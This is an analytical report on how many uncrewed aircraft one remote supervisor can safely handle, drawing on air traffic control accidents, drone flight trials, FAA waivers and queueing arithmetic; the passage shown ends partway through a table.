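In a remote tower, a controller watches an airport through cameras instead of a window. A small airport may have long gaps between flights, so giving one controller two or three airports could save on staff.

European planners expect one controller to handle more than one airport only where traffic is light. eATM Portal's *Multiple Remote Tower Module* describes pairs of airports with six simultaneous movements in total, including vehicles on the airfield, and up to 20 movements an hour. The controller in the 2025 Washington accident had up to 12 aircraft at a single airport. The number of airports per controller is therefore a poor measure of workload unless it comes with a limit on traffic.

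Norway has the most relevant experience. In an early live trial, described in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Remote tower for two low-density airports* (2014), one person in Bodø served Røst airport and the Værøy heliport, which both had very little traffic. In 2026 the Norwegian aviation authority allowed the airport operator Avinor to try this arrangement with four pairs of airports, from February 10 until the end of September. Avinor does not appear to have published the results.

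The people in the 2026 trial are flight information officers, according to ATC Network's *Avinor starts multiple airport operations trials*. They tell pilots about traffic and conditions but, unlike controllers, don't give clearances, so the pilots have more responsibility for avoiding each other. A successful trial would be only indirect evidence about controllers, and even weaker evidence about people responsible for uncrewed aircraft.

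Avinor also has a more cautious "advanced sequential" mode, described in slides by Duestad. One officer serves two airports, but aircraft may move at only one of them at a time. This prevents overlapping demand but makes some flights wait.

The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, has a policy that controllers should not have to provide remote services to more than one airport at the same time (IFATCA, 2024). It represents controllers, so it has an interest in jobs as well as safety, but official guidance is also less developed for serving several airports at once. ICAO's procedures refer only to guidance on serving one airport at a time (IFATCA, 2025), although the European regulator EASA now has guidance on serving either one or several.

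### Überlingen, 2002

Late on July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One controller in Zurich was responsible for three aircraft, including these two, which is far below any threshold for a sector.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, shows that the number of aircraft per controller was a poor measure of workload that night. Two controllers were on shift, but one had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, leaving the other to cover two workstations, each with its own radar screen and radio frequency. In the last five minutes before the collision, he gave more attention to the third aircraft, an Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. Its crew used a different frequency from the other two, so pilots sometimes called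 him on both frequencies at once.

Maintenance work had also turned off the visual conflict warning without his knowledge. His direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were down for the same reason, and the backup had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but couldn't get through.

The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their system's instruction, but the Tupolev's pilots continued to follow the controller's.

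The BFU names two immediate causes: controllers noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advice of their collision avoidance system. It identifies incomplete and partly contradictory rules on such systems as an underlying cause, along with two management failures at the Swiss air navigation company. Managers had not made sure that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and for years they had tolerated one controller resting while the other worked alone.

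The controller didn't know what the other people in the control room did, even though one was a manager who was there to support him. Counting everyone in the room would have made the ratio look even safer. The BFU recommended that Zurich have at least two controllers actively working at all times, one more if it also handled approaches to Friedrichshafen, and further staff to cover breaks.

### Washington, 2025

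On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The tower normally had separate positions for helicopters and for local control, which handles aircraft using the runways, but one controller was working both that night.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chairwoman gave Congress the final report's analysis before publication (Homendy, 2026). The controller had between seven and 12 aircraft in the 20 minutes before the collision. He felt "a little overwhelmed" with about ten, but this passed when a helicopter left. He would have asked for someone to take over the helicopters if two more had arrived.

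Traffic then rose again, and about 90 seconds before the collision the controller was responsible for 12 aircraft. In the last two minutes there were 29 radio transmissions, about one every four seconds. They involved six of the aircraft, but he also had to keep track of the other six. A workload estimate based only on radio calls would have left out half of his aircraft.

Staff were available to separate the positions. The supervisor later said there had been no need because only one helicopter at a time had been present in the previous hour, but at times there had been five. He had been on position for more than four hours, and investigators thought this had probably made him less alert. The limits on working without a break applied to controllers but not to supervisors.

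With separate positions, one controller would have had seven aeroplanes and the other five helicopters at the 90-second mark. Homendy reports the conclusion that the positions should have been separate, and that the helicopter crew "might have" received a better and earlier warning. Some controllers preferred the combined position because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague, which is a reasonable argument when traffic is light.

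An assistant was also helping to watch the traffic, so there were six aircraft per person if she is counted. She was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the conflict alert sounded, about 20 seconds before the collision. The NTSB concluded that she should have been watching the aircraft in the air. The analysis cites research in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events, depending on the event. Someone who monitors many aircraft can easily miss a 20-second response deadline, even when no one else is waiting for their attention.

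However, staffing was not the main cause of the collision. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its finding of probable cause: the agency placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and failed to act on warnings. It then lists the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so. It includes the workload of the combined positions as an additional causal factor, along with the lack of a process for assessing risks as they arose.

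A few months before the accident, the tower had dropped its requirement to record why staff combined the positions, so investigators couldn't find out why they did so that day. The NTSB has recommended that all towers log each time they combine another position with local control, and why. Companies that supervise uncrewed aircraft could do the same when one person takes over a colleague's flights at night or during a break. Otherwise, their published ratio may apply for only part of the day.

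### The pilots on board

Air traffic control is a limited precedent for uncrewed aircraft mainly because nearly every aircraft has pilots on board to fly it and deal with its failures. Under the old American formula, if an airliner with two pilots takes six minutes to cross a sector, the controller spends 36 seconds on the flight and the pilots together spend 12 minutes. The controller therefore provides about 5% of the human attention. If automation replaces the pilots, some of the remaining 95% may no longer be needed, but the remote supervisor has to do whatever the automation can't. A sector threshold of 15 aircraft doesn't include any time for that work.

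Busy controllers also delegate work to pilots. In Washington, the controller twice approved the helicopter crew's request to keep clear of the airliner by sight. Each approval took seconds and left the monitoring to the crew. The collision shows that delegation can fail, but it is one way a single controller can manage 12 aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft would need a reliable system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft before its supervisor could delegate the same task to it.

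### Are remote operators like airline dispatchers?

Airline dispatchers also look after several flights each from the ground. They share responsibility with the captain for the flight plan, route and altitude, and for keeping the flight legal. When Markey compared robotaxi companies' remote staff with dispatchers, he was mainly pointing out that dispatchers need a federal certificate and robotaxi staff don't.

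Waymo replies that its agents don't monitor trips as dispatchers do, and it is right about the difference in workload. A dispatcher with 20 flights is responsible for all of them continuously, while a Waymo agent handles one request at a time. But this doesn't answer the argument for certification, because even brief advice can be wrong, as it was when a Waymo agent misjudged the school bus in Austin. The driverless truck company Aurora is more willing to make a similar comparison. Interiano describes its specialists as giving trucks information or advice, as traditional dispatchers do for human drivers.

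Airline dispatchers are a better comparison for the people who plan uncrewed flights than for those who supervise them. A dispatcher makes decisions jointly with a captain, who is on board and can act if conditions change. Wisk plans to give scheduling and dispatch to a fleet manager, and the number of flights an airline dispatcher handles could help estimate that person's workload. That number is much less relevant to the supervisor who has to watch three aircraft with no captain on board.

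## Which features of flight change how many vehicles one person can supervise?

While an air traffic controller deals with one aircraft, the pilots of the others keep flying them. An uncrewed aircraft has to operate safely on its own until its supervisor is free, and most can't stop in the air. But flight has advantages over driving, such as planned routes and fewer obstacles. How much each difference matters depends on the aircraft. A small delivery drone can hover or land in a field, whereas a large cargo plane normally needs a runway.

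### Three requests at once

If three vehicles need help at the same moment and one operator spends 45 seconds on each, the third vehicle waits 90 seconds. A driverless truck stands still during that wait, and the mine loses a little production, about eight to ten tonnes of rock at the rate Roy Hill's trucks were working in late 2025. An aircraft flying at 60 knots travels about 2.8 km while it waits, and another 1.4 km while the operator helps it.

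On a clear route, the extra distance may do no harm. But if the aircraft needs help because of a storm or another aircraft ahead, 2.8 km could be too far. Much depends on what it can do by itself:

| Third vehicle | During the 90-second wait | What limits a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck | Stands still | Lost production |
| Aircraft that continues on its route | Travels 2.8 km at 60 knots | Traffic, weather or terrain ahead |
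| Drone that hovers | Stays in place | Battery |
| Aeroplane that circles | Stays in one area | Fuel and nearby traffic |
| Aircraft that lands itself | Continues to a landing site | Whether the site is free |
| Drone with an automatic parachute | Reaches the ground | Danger to people below |

Stopping can also cause harm, as when Waymo cars blocked emergency vehicles during the San Francisco blackout. But a stopped vehicle doesn't get any closer to a hazard while it waits.

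The parachute example uses figures from *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023), which covers an FAA-funded project that tested one operator with up to six security drones. A parachute descent should take about 22 seconds, so a drone that deploys its parachute automatically lands before the operator is free. If the operator has to trigger the parachute, which takes two seconds, the drone may wait 90 seconds for the operator to become available.

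Ljungren's figures also suggest that 45 seconds per request is realistic. When a drone has to avoid another aircraft, the operator spends about 13 seconds on the individual steps and checks the drone for two seconds in every ten until it is back at its normal height. The manoeuvre lasts nearly three minutes and takes about 44 seconds of the operator's attention in total.

An operator can shorten the wait by doing the urgent part of each request first. Responding to an alert and starting the drone's descent should take at most nine seconds, so the third drone would wait 18 seconds instead of 90. In the flight tests, ten such responses took 3.9 seconds on average. The slowest took 24.7 seconds, because two other drones were already avoiding aircraft.

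The other nine responses averaged about 1.6 seconds, so waiting in a queue can't explain most of that delay. Ljungren attributes the delay to the mental load of the first two conflicts, one of which came from an alert that was set too cautiously and confused the operator. All the drones still kept a safe distance from other aircraft.

She considers three simultaneous conflicts extremely unlikely if the drones fly at widely separated sites, each at least five miles from an airport. Two of the six test sites were at an active airport. The ratio of six drones per operator therefore applies to quiet airspace.

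Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, found a similar effect with larger aircraft. In their NASA simulation, 15 drone pilots, most with military experience, each controlled one, three or five aircraft. The number of aircraft made no significant difference to how quickly they responded to a single alert. But when two aircraft had alerts at once, pilots took about 30 seconds to respond to the one they weren't already looking at, compared with 15 seconds when only that aircraft had an alert.

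The pilots kept the required distance in 99% of conflicts, and only one of the three failures was due to a late response. Supervising more aircraft hardly slowed a pilot's response to a single alert, but it meant that a pilot could get several alerts at once.

### Fuel and batteries set a deadline

An aircraft that can hover or circle can wait only as long as its energy lasts. Its response deadline is roughly:

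time available = flying time left − time to reach a landing site − reserve

Suppose a drone has enough battery for 12 more minutes, is seven minutes from its base and should land with three minutes in reserve, so the operator has two minutes to help it. If it were the third aircraft in the three-request example, the operator would finish helping it after 135 seconds, 15 seconds too late.

Wind can bring this deadline forward for many aircraft at once. A drone that flies at 60 knots covers ten nautical miles in ten minutes in still air, but needs 15 minutes against a 20-knot headwind. Every such drone ten nautical miles downwind of its base needs the same five extra minutes to return.

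Automation can meet the deadline without the operator. In Ljungren's flight tests, drones with low batteries began returning about one second after the alert, although there were only two such returns. Operators occasionally didn't notice that a drone had started to return, which matters much less if the drone can land unaided. If it can't, the operator faces a new deadline when it reaches the landing site.

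### When the radio link fails

A car or truck that loses its connection can usually stop. An aircraft has to keep flying on a preset plan, and its supervisor can't change that plan until the link returns. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, describe the usual sequence for a large aircraft:

1. The link deteriorates for a set time before the aircraft treats it as lost. A proposal to ICAO allows 30 seconds near an airport and four minutes elsewhere.
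2. The aircraft transmits a code to alert controllers.
3. It continues on its current route for a while, so that controllers and nearby pilots can react.
4. It then follows its preset plan, for example by continuing to its destination or diverting to another airport.

An aircraft cruising at 160 knots would travel about 20 km in the four minutes before it treated the link as lost.

The researchers simulated 99 cargo flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport, using traffic recorded on one morning. They assumed that the link never came back. On four of the five lost-link routes, the typical flight came within three nautical miles and 1,000 feet of three other aircraft. On the fifth, which crossed the busy airspace around Dallas–Fort Worth, the typical flight came that close to six other aircraft. Routing flights around that airspace reduced the number to three.

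These figures show how many aircraft a controller would have to redirect, or how many pilots would have to avoid the uncrewed aircraft by sight. They don't represent near-collisions, because nobody in the simulation tried to move out of the way. A lost link therefore shifts work from the remote supervisor to other people. If one failure cut off three aircraft in the same area, controllers or pilots might have to move nine to 18 others, however many supervisors the company had on duty.

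Short interruptions to the command link are common enough to affect how many drones one person can supervise. In 274 test flights, the drone company Skyward (2022) recorded a full link 98.22% of the time, which leaves about a minute per flying hour without one. If interruptions were independent across drones, an operator with six drones would have at least one without a full link about 10% of the time, and an operator with 20 drones about 30% of the time. Many interruptions may be too short or too slight to count as a lost link, so a supervisor needs alerts that exclude the harmless ones.

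Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2016) collected accounts of 90 incidents from remote pilots. Those involving the link included lost connections, radio interference and accidental transfers of control. The collection doesn't show how often any of these happen, but accidental transfers are a particular concern if supervisors regularly pass aircraft to each other.

### Traffic that nobody is tracking

A mine can require every vehicle in the pit to carry a tracking device, but a company flying uncrewed aircraft can't require this of other aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their position using equipment called ADS-B, but others don't, and their pilots may not be talking to a controller.

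In the simulation by Monk and colleagues, the uncrewed aircraft could detect traffic up to 15 nautical miles away with ADS-B but only eight with radar. At a closing speed of 300 knots, ADS-B would give three minutes' notice and radar 96 seconds. A supervisor who was busy for the first 90 seconds after a radar detection would have six seconds left.

Untracked aircraft can also turn an automatic task into a manual one. Ljungren's drones descended automatically when an aircraft with ADS-B came too close. For aircraft without ADS-B, the operator had to start the descent, often with help from people on the ground. A company could therefore justify more drones per supervisor where the automation can detect all traffic, with the help of sensors on the drone if necessary.

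### Weather and the lack of a field crew

Storms can affect a whole fleet, and supervisors don't always notice quickly when the weather changes. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots from the delivery company Wing in a simulation of the Dallas–Fort Worth area. Near the end of each hour-long trial, a new weather report showed conditions in which the pilots should have paused launches.

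In the first trial, more than two minutes after the report changed, four of the six pilots apparently hadn't reacted, and three still hadn't after more than five minutes. They knew an update was due, but it appeared as plain text on a simplified display. An automatic alert would probably help more than giving each pilot fewer drones, because a single report covered the whole area.

A pilot can pause launches with one command, however many drones they supervise. Landing the drones already in flight could be much harder. Pilots can order drones to land immediately, though they rarely do. Adams and colleagues left that command out of the experiment to focus on monitoring and first reactions, and to make the trials less variable. Their results therefore don't show how well one person could cope if dozens of drones had to land at once.

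*A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar problem, in which sudden airspace closures meant that several drones needed new routes at once. Pilots nearly always avoided the closed areas, but responded faster and reported much less workload when software helped them choose the routes. Because of the pandemic, the pilots gave their commands verbally to a researcher, so their response times may not match those in a real control room.

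An attendant can walk to a stopped driverless train and drive it manually, but nobody can board an aircraft in flight to restart a computer or look for smoke. Field staff can recover the aircraft after it lands, but until then the automation and the remote staff have to handle any problem without them.

A company can partly make up for this by having another supervisor take over the aircraft with the problem. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) describes such a plan at NASA's Langley centre, where one operator would concentrate on the "unhealthy" aircraft. In a large control room, keeping a spare person for this only slightly reduces the number of aircraft per person. Ten supervisors with three aircraft each, plus one spare person, would average 2.7 aircraft per person on duty, compared with 1.5 for a single supervisor with three aircraft, plus one spare person.

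People on the ground can also help during a flight. In Ljungren's tests, a safety pilot stood near each real drone and reported traffic and weather, including the cloud height and visibility that the operator's weather display didn't show. A test with three real and three simulated drones therefore needed at least five people (the operator, a supervisor and three safety pilots), but the ratio of six drones per operator counts only the operator.

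### What makes flight easier to supervise

Aircraft rarely meet the obstacles, such as double-parked vans, that led Cruise's cars to request help every four to five miles. But aircraft are also faster, so they must request help less often per mile to match a car's hourly rate. A drone at 60 knots covers four to five miles in about four minutes, while a car averaging 15 mph takes 16 to 20. For one operator to supervise as many drones as cars, each drone would have to need help less than a quarter as often per mile.

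Low flights still have to avoid hills and buildings. In the experiment by Sadler and colleagues, pilots usually had to send a drone only one new route when it could simply turn, but often had to send several when terrain was in the way.

Companies can arrange much of the separation between uncrewed aircraft before take-off. *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight Multi Operator* describes a NASA simulation in which drone operators in the same area shared their flight plans through a traffic management service. Ljungren's project kept its drones apart by flying each one in a separate area.

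Conflicts can grow with the square of the number of aircraft, as they do in an air traffic sector. If shared flight plans keep a company's own aircraft apart, a supervisor's work should grow more slowly as the company adds more. The plans protect less against crewed aircraft that haven't shared their plans, or against a drone that has to leave its route. They also can't make the next aircraft stop, as railway signalling can with a train.

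Being able to delay launches is probably the most useful advantage. Aircraft can't stay up indefinitely, so after a pause in launches, the remaining flights end within a predictable time. Suppose 76 drones are in the air, each flight lasts ten minutes, and departures are evenly spaced. If the operator pauses launches, about 38 drones will still be flying after five minutes and none after ten, provided they can all land normally. In contrast, Waymo's cars were still getting stuck long after the company suspended service in San Francisco.

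Training and licensing should also help, although the experiments don't compare licensed pilots with other people. Wing's pilots all held FAA drone certificates and had supervised uncrewed aircraft for about three years on average. They reacted better to the weather change in their second trial, even though it had more drones, and Adams and colleagues think they had probably learned from the first. That suggests supervisors should practise rare events in a simulator. However, a company that needs trained pilots can't quickly hire more when a storm comes.

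### Small delivery drones

The case for letting one person supervise many aircraft is strongest for delivery drones. They can often hover or land unaided, they carry no passengers, and software can handle the whole delivery. In Wing's system, software assigns the orders and flies the drones, while the pilot mostly watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather.

Adams and colleagues compared pilots' workload with an average of about 30 drones in flight and with about 76. They estimated workload using sensors that measured heart rate, eye movements and other signs of effort. The estimates did not rise significantly with the larger number of drones and generally stayed in the normal range.

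Before the trials, the researchers had modelled the work of watching the drones with this formula:

workload = workload for one drone × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

Here n is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the result by only 17%, because people scan a group more efficiently than they inspect each drone separately. With other tasks included, the model still predicted overload in both cases, but the measurements didn't show any.

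The experiment by Adams and colleagues suggests that trained pilots can watch the airspace for dozens of reliable drones if they rarely have to deal with any one of them. Adams and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. They tested only six pilots, and all six had the larger number of drones in their second trial, when practice could have hidden any increase in workload.

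One person can struggle to supervise a large group that needs more direction. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, cites field tests in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, and that person's workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

### Large cargo aircraft

A large cargo aircraft can carry enough fuel to circle for a long time, which makes many of its requests to the operator less urgent. But it usually needs a runway, flies among airliners and needs instructions from air traffic controllers. It is also too heavy for a parachute landing to be a routine fallback.

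The best evidence on this type comes from Monk and colleagues, who simulated aircraft based on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone. The pilots planned the routes, flew the aircraft to areas of interest and had to remember when each aircraft should leave. With one aircraft, they left it circling an average of 16 seconds longer than necessary. The average delay rose to 76 seconds with three aircraft and 214 seconds with five.

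With five aircraft instead of three, the pilots completed more missions in total (12.7 compared with 9.3) but fewer per aircraft (2.5 compared with 3.1). They reported that three aircraft were about as many as they could comfortably manage.

For a cargo company, this loss of efficiency could limit the ratio before safety does. Software that sent each aircraft to its next destination would remove much of the delay, so three isn't a permanent limit. An aircraft that circles unnecessarily also uses fuel it might need later, so poor efficiency could become a safety problem.

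### Passenger air taxis

An air taxi may be able to land in a much smaller space than a cargo plane, but hovering uses a lot of its battery. With people on board, landing in a field or under a parachute is a last resort. A passenger who becomes ill also limits how long the flight can continue, even if the aircraft is working normally, and there is no crew to help.

Air taxis in busy airspace also need regular contact with controllers. In Saephan and Sadler's experiment, each northbound flight involved seven radio calls. Better flight automation wouldn't remove those calls unless controllers could exchange the same information digitally.

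Wisk and NASA tested this more directly in a simulation in which one supervisor oversaw three aircraft. The aircraft flew between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport in California, and the supervisor spoke to controllers during normal flights and emergencies. The team measured the supervisor's response times, task completion times, workload and awareness of the situation.

Aerospace Testing International wrote that the simulation showed one supervisor could manage three aircraft. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* described it more cautiously as an evaluation of whether one person could. Neither account gives measurements, so readers can't tell how close the supervisor came to missing a deadline or whether two aircraft ever needed help at once.

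## What ratios has aviation approved, and do the other industries' figures support them?

Regulators have let one pilot fly five or six small drones at once, and a newsletter reports an approval for 50. The US FAA still approves such flights one company at a time, based on each company's equipment and procedures. Figures from robotaxis, mines and railways don't appear to have influenced these decisions.

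### The FAA's proposed rule

The FAA published its proposed Part 108 rule on August 7, 2025, and the law gave it 16 months to issue a final version. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on December 3, four days before the deadline, that the White House was still reviewing the text. Until a final rule takes effect, companies that want one pilot to fly several drones need a waiver or an exemption.

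The proposal doesn't set a number of aircraft per person. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary, a company could not give a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. Because this limit covers emergencies, a company could not justify its ratio with data from normal conditions alone. The FAA would decide case by case on proposals to fly several drones, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

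The proposal does limit the size of some fleets. A company with a package delivery permit could have up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds each. For a larger fleet it would need an operating certificate, which involves a closer FAA review and a formal safety management system. A company with 100 drones might have one flight coordinator or 20, and in either case would have to show that each coordinator could handle their share of the work.

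The proposal's job titles are easy to confuse. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts found the draft inconsistent about when a single supervisor may oversee a whole automated fleet. But the operations supervisor, whom Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes as the "final authority" on safety, doesn't have to watch any drones, so the relevant measure of workload is the number of drones per flight coordinator.

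Flight coordinators would send high-level commands through an automated system. Industry groups complained that this would effectively rule out flying a drone by hand, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The restriction would help with staffing, because a request for help could never turn into several minutes of manual flying, as it can when a Tesla operator has to drive a car remotely. But it would also remove a last resort if the automation can't find a safe place to land.

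Companies would also have to record the date, time and duration of each flight and the names of the staff assigned to it. The FAA could use those records to calculate how many drones each coordinator was supervising at any minute, which no outsider can do for a robotaxi company. Companies would report unplanned landings and lost communications too. The fact sheet doesn't mention records of requests that a coordinator resolves during a flight, and without those the FAA could not calculate how busy coordinators are.

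### What regulators have approved so far

The public figures for small drones range from one to 50 per pilot, but they are not equally reliable:

| Company | Drones per pilot | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| UPS Flight Forward, United States | 1 at first | FAA exemption, 2023 |
| Swoop Aero, Australia | Up to 5 | Press reports of a 2022 approval |
| Zipline, United States | Up to 6 | FAA waiver, January 2025 to September 2028 |
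| Manna, Ireland | Up to 20 | The company's own description |
| Wing, Australia | 50 | A newsletter from May 2026 |

The best-documented ratio above one drone per pilot is Zipline's. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows each pilot to operate up to six drones, all inside one defined block of airspace. The drones must follow planned routes and carry parachutes and backup flight controls. The control station must alert the pilot if a drone loses its link, leaves its area or performs poorly, and must have automatic emergency actions set up. A failure in one drone must not affect the others.

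The waiver doesn't explain why the limit is six. Any workload evidence would be in Zipline's application, which the waiver refers to for safety measures. The waiver also doesn't lift the separate rule that someone must be able to see each drone, so Zipline needs other approvals for longer flights and may have a different ratio for them.

The FAA's 2022 *Certificate of Waiver* already let Zipline fly several drones per pilot and relaxed a visibility limit. The 2025 version also covers flights over people and moving vehicles. This stepwise expansion is cautious, but the waivers contain no results from the earlier flights.

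The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) for UPS's drone airline describes the evidence in more detail. UPS wanted to move its pilots to a control centre in Kentucky and use a ground radar instead of people to watch the sky. It cited over 10,000 completed flights and three rounds of testing, which covered whether the radar could track aircraft accurately, whether it worked with the pilot's display, and whether the pilot could use it to avoid other aircraft.

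All of this supported a ratio of one drone per pilot. The pilot must choose a manoeuvre when the radar predicts that an aircraft will come within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, which UPS defines as too close. A light aircraft at 100 knots covers 2,000 feet in about 12 seconds. The alert comes before the aircraft is that close, but a pilot with several drones near the same aircraft would have little time for each.

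The exemption also shows that the number of drones per pilot can be a poor guide to total staffing. In UPS's example, a route with an on-site pilot and two observers would need three observers if the pilot worked remotely, raising the total from three people to four. With the radar, about two ground crew would replace the observers, for a total of three. If every drone kept its own two ground crew, going from one drone per pilot to ten would cut staff per drone only from 3 to 2.1.

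Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority approved Swoop Aero for five drones per pilot. ZDNet's *Swoop Aero gets green light from Australian aviation authority for drone centre* also gives this number. Australian Aviation reported that the company planned to use the same systems for up to 30 drones per pilot across three continents, but that plan doesn't show what the regulator would accept.

The figure of 50 would be the most significant, if correct. JLW Newsletter's *Logistics & Drone Delivery* reports that the same authority approved it for Wing in Logan, a city near Brisbane, and calls it a threefold increase. No document from the regulator appears to confirm this. Adams and colleagues' simulation with about 76 drones makes 50 plausible for monitoring, but it didn't test landing many drones at once.

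Wing doesn't give a ratio for its American centres. In 2021 it asked the FAA for permission to control drones from a central hub, according to the Virginia Department of Aviation's *Wing seeks exemption for remote drone operation*. It has since opened centres in California and Texas, where it says pilots oversee many flights across whole service areas.

In Europe, the clearest public figure also comes from a company. Manna describes one remote operator supervising up to 20 drones, according to Sacra's *BVLOS Enables Scalable Drone Delivery*. The Irish authorities may allow that ratio, but Manna's description doesn't prove that they approved it. No comparable ratio from a British or European Union regulator appears to be public.

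### Did anyone cite the other industries?

Neither Zipline's 2025 waiver nor the FAA's fact sheet cites robotaxis, mines, railways or air traffic control as a reason to allow more aircraft per person. The evidence UPS offered came from its own flights and tests. In January 2026, the FAA requested more public comments in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* on right of way and on equipment that makes aircraft visible to each other electronically.

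Wing has come closest to making a comparison. In a blog post announcing its remote centre, the company likened a day there to air traffic control, DT Next reported. The comparison fits the monitoring part of the job, but it doesn't support a ratio, because the aircraft a controller handles have pilots on board.

The FAA's practice of approving each system separately is sensible, because Zipline's parachutes and automatic emergency actions are better evidence of whether a pilot can safely look away from a drone than the number of cars per remote operator in Phoenix. But it also makes it easy to overlook what other industries have learned about handling many requests for help at once. Zipline's waiver, for example, has conditions covering a failure that spreads from one drone to another, but no test in which all six drones need the pilot at once for the same external reason.

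### Two fleets and the same five questions

The precedents look different for a large fleet of delivery drones and for a few large cargo aircraft.

| Question | Small delivery drones | Large cargo aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| What does the operator do? | Watches weather and traffic, and gives simple commands | Follows particular flights, changes plans and talks to controllers |
| Who detects trouble? | Mostly the automation | The automation for faults, often the operator for problems with the plan |
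| What happens if nobody answers? | The drone returns, lands or uses a parachute, usually within minutes | The aircraft continues or circles, then needs a runway |
| How often does it need help? | Companies don't publish this | Regularly, because even a normal flight involves contact with controllers |
| Do requests come together? | Yes, in storms and sudden airspace closures | Yes, if an airport closes or many links fail |

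Manna's figure of 20 small drones per person seems similar to the ratios on the ground. Waymo has an estimated 14 to 23 moving cars per agent, SkyTrain has up to 23 trains per mainline operator, and a typical mine has about 25 trucks per controller. This does not show that 20 is a natural limit for a person, because each ratio depends on different conditions, such as cars that can wait, reserved roads in mines and railway signalling.

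Drones have none of these in full. If their automation is good enough, the right number could also be well above 25, but the ground figures can't show whether it is, because drone companies don't publish how often a drone needs a person or for how long.

Several of the other industries' practices apply to drones better than their ratios do. Robotaxi companies let any qualified agent answer the next request. Drone companies could do the same for brief tasks, such as choosing a new route, if every operator knows the area and the aircraft type. Zipline's waiver restricts this by requiring a dedicated pilot for each block of airspace and barring pilots from covering two blocks at once. As a partial alternative, UPS has a supervisor in the control centre who can help several pilots.

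A company could apply the FAA's proposed duty by estimating a coordinator's workload task by task, as EUROCONTROL does for air traffic controllers. It would need its own task timings and would have to repeat the calculation for an emergency, but it would then have a reason for assigning each coordinator 15 drones or 40.

Controlled access, which helps mines so much, is only partly available to drones. Under the proposed rule, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some airspace. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft using airports or heliports, flying in the busier classes of controlled airspace or flying over the most densely populated areas. The rule would make the crewed aircraft's pilot responsible for avoiding a drone that may be too small to see in time, but it wouldn't give the coordinator any extra warning. The Government Accountability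 Office, which audits federal agencies, also found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

These choices will affect many jobs. Zipline plans to make up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). If 130,000 deliveries were spread evenly over 12 hours and each flight lasted ten minutes, about 1,800 drones would be in the air at once. Zipline would then need about 300 pilots on duty if each supervised six drones, or 36 if each supervised 50.

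### Thirty drones in a storm

Suppose a company has 100 drones in the air and five operators who share them, or 20 drones per operator. Each drone needs attention 1% of the time, and each request takes one minute. The fleet therefore generates 60 requests an hour, and each operator is busy 20% of the time. By the Erlang C formula, about 0.4% of requests have to wait, or roughly one every four hours.

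A manager could reasonably conclude that five operators are too many, since each would be busy only 20% of the time and too little work may become a problem below 40%. With two operators, or 50 drones each, each would be busy 50% of the time. A third of requests would have to wait, and those would wait a minute on average, which might be acceptable on a calm day.

Then a storm arrives, and 30 of the drones each need 60 seconds of attention at the same moment. The five operators can handle five drones a minute, so they finish the last one after six minutes if they postpone everything else. The other 70 drones would make about four ordinary requests in that time, which would take about another minute to clear. Two operators would need 15 minutes for the 30 drones alone.

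Whether six minutes is too long depends on the batteries. Suppose each drone hovers until an operator has dealt with it, then flies to its landing site. It can hover for four minutes and still land with three minutes of battery in reserve. The operators deal with 20 drones within those four minutes. The next five land with two minutes left and the last five with one, so all 30 land, but ten use part of their reserve.

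If a headwind adds two minutes to each drone's trip, each drone can hover for only two minutes before using its reserve, so the operators finish ten in time. Of the last ten, five reach their landing sites with empty batteries and five run out a minute before they arrive.

US rules normally require a rotorcraft flying by sight to carry enough fuel for 20 minutes beyond its destination. With that much spare battery, every drone in the example would land safely, but UPS's exemption includes relief from the rule. The extra battery would be heavy for a drone whose whole flight lasts ten minutes, so a company may find it more practical to shorten the queue.

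The table shows the effects of different changes. With the launch stop, assuming ten-minute flights and evenly spaced departures, 50 drones are still flying when the storm arrives and 30% of them need help.

| Change | Drones that need an operator | Last one finished after |
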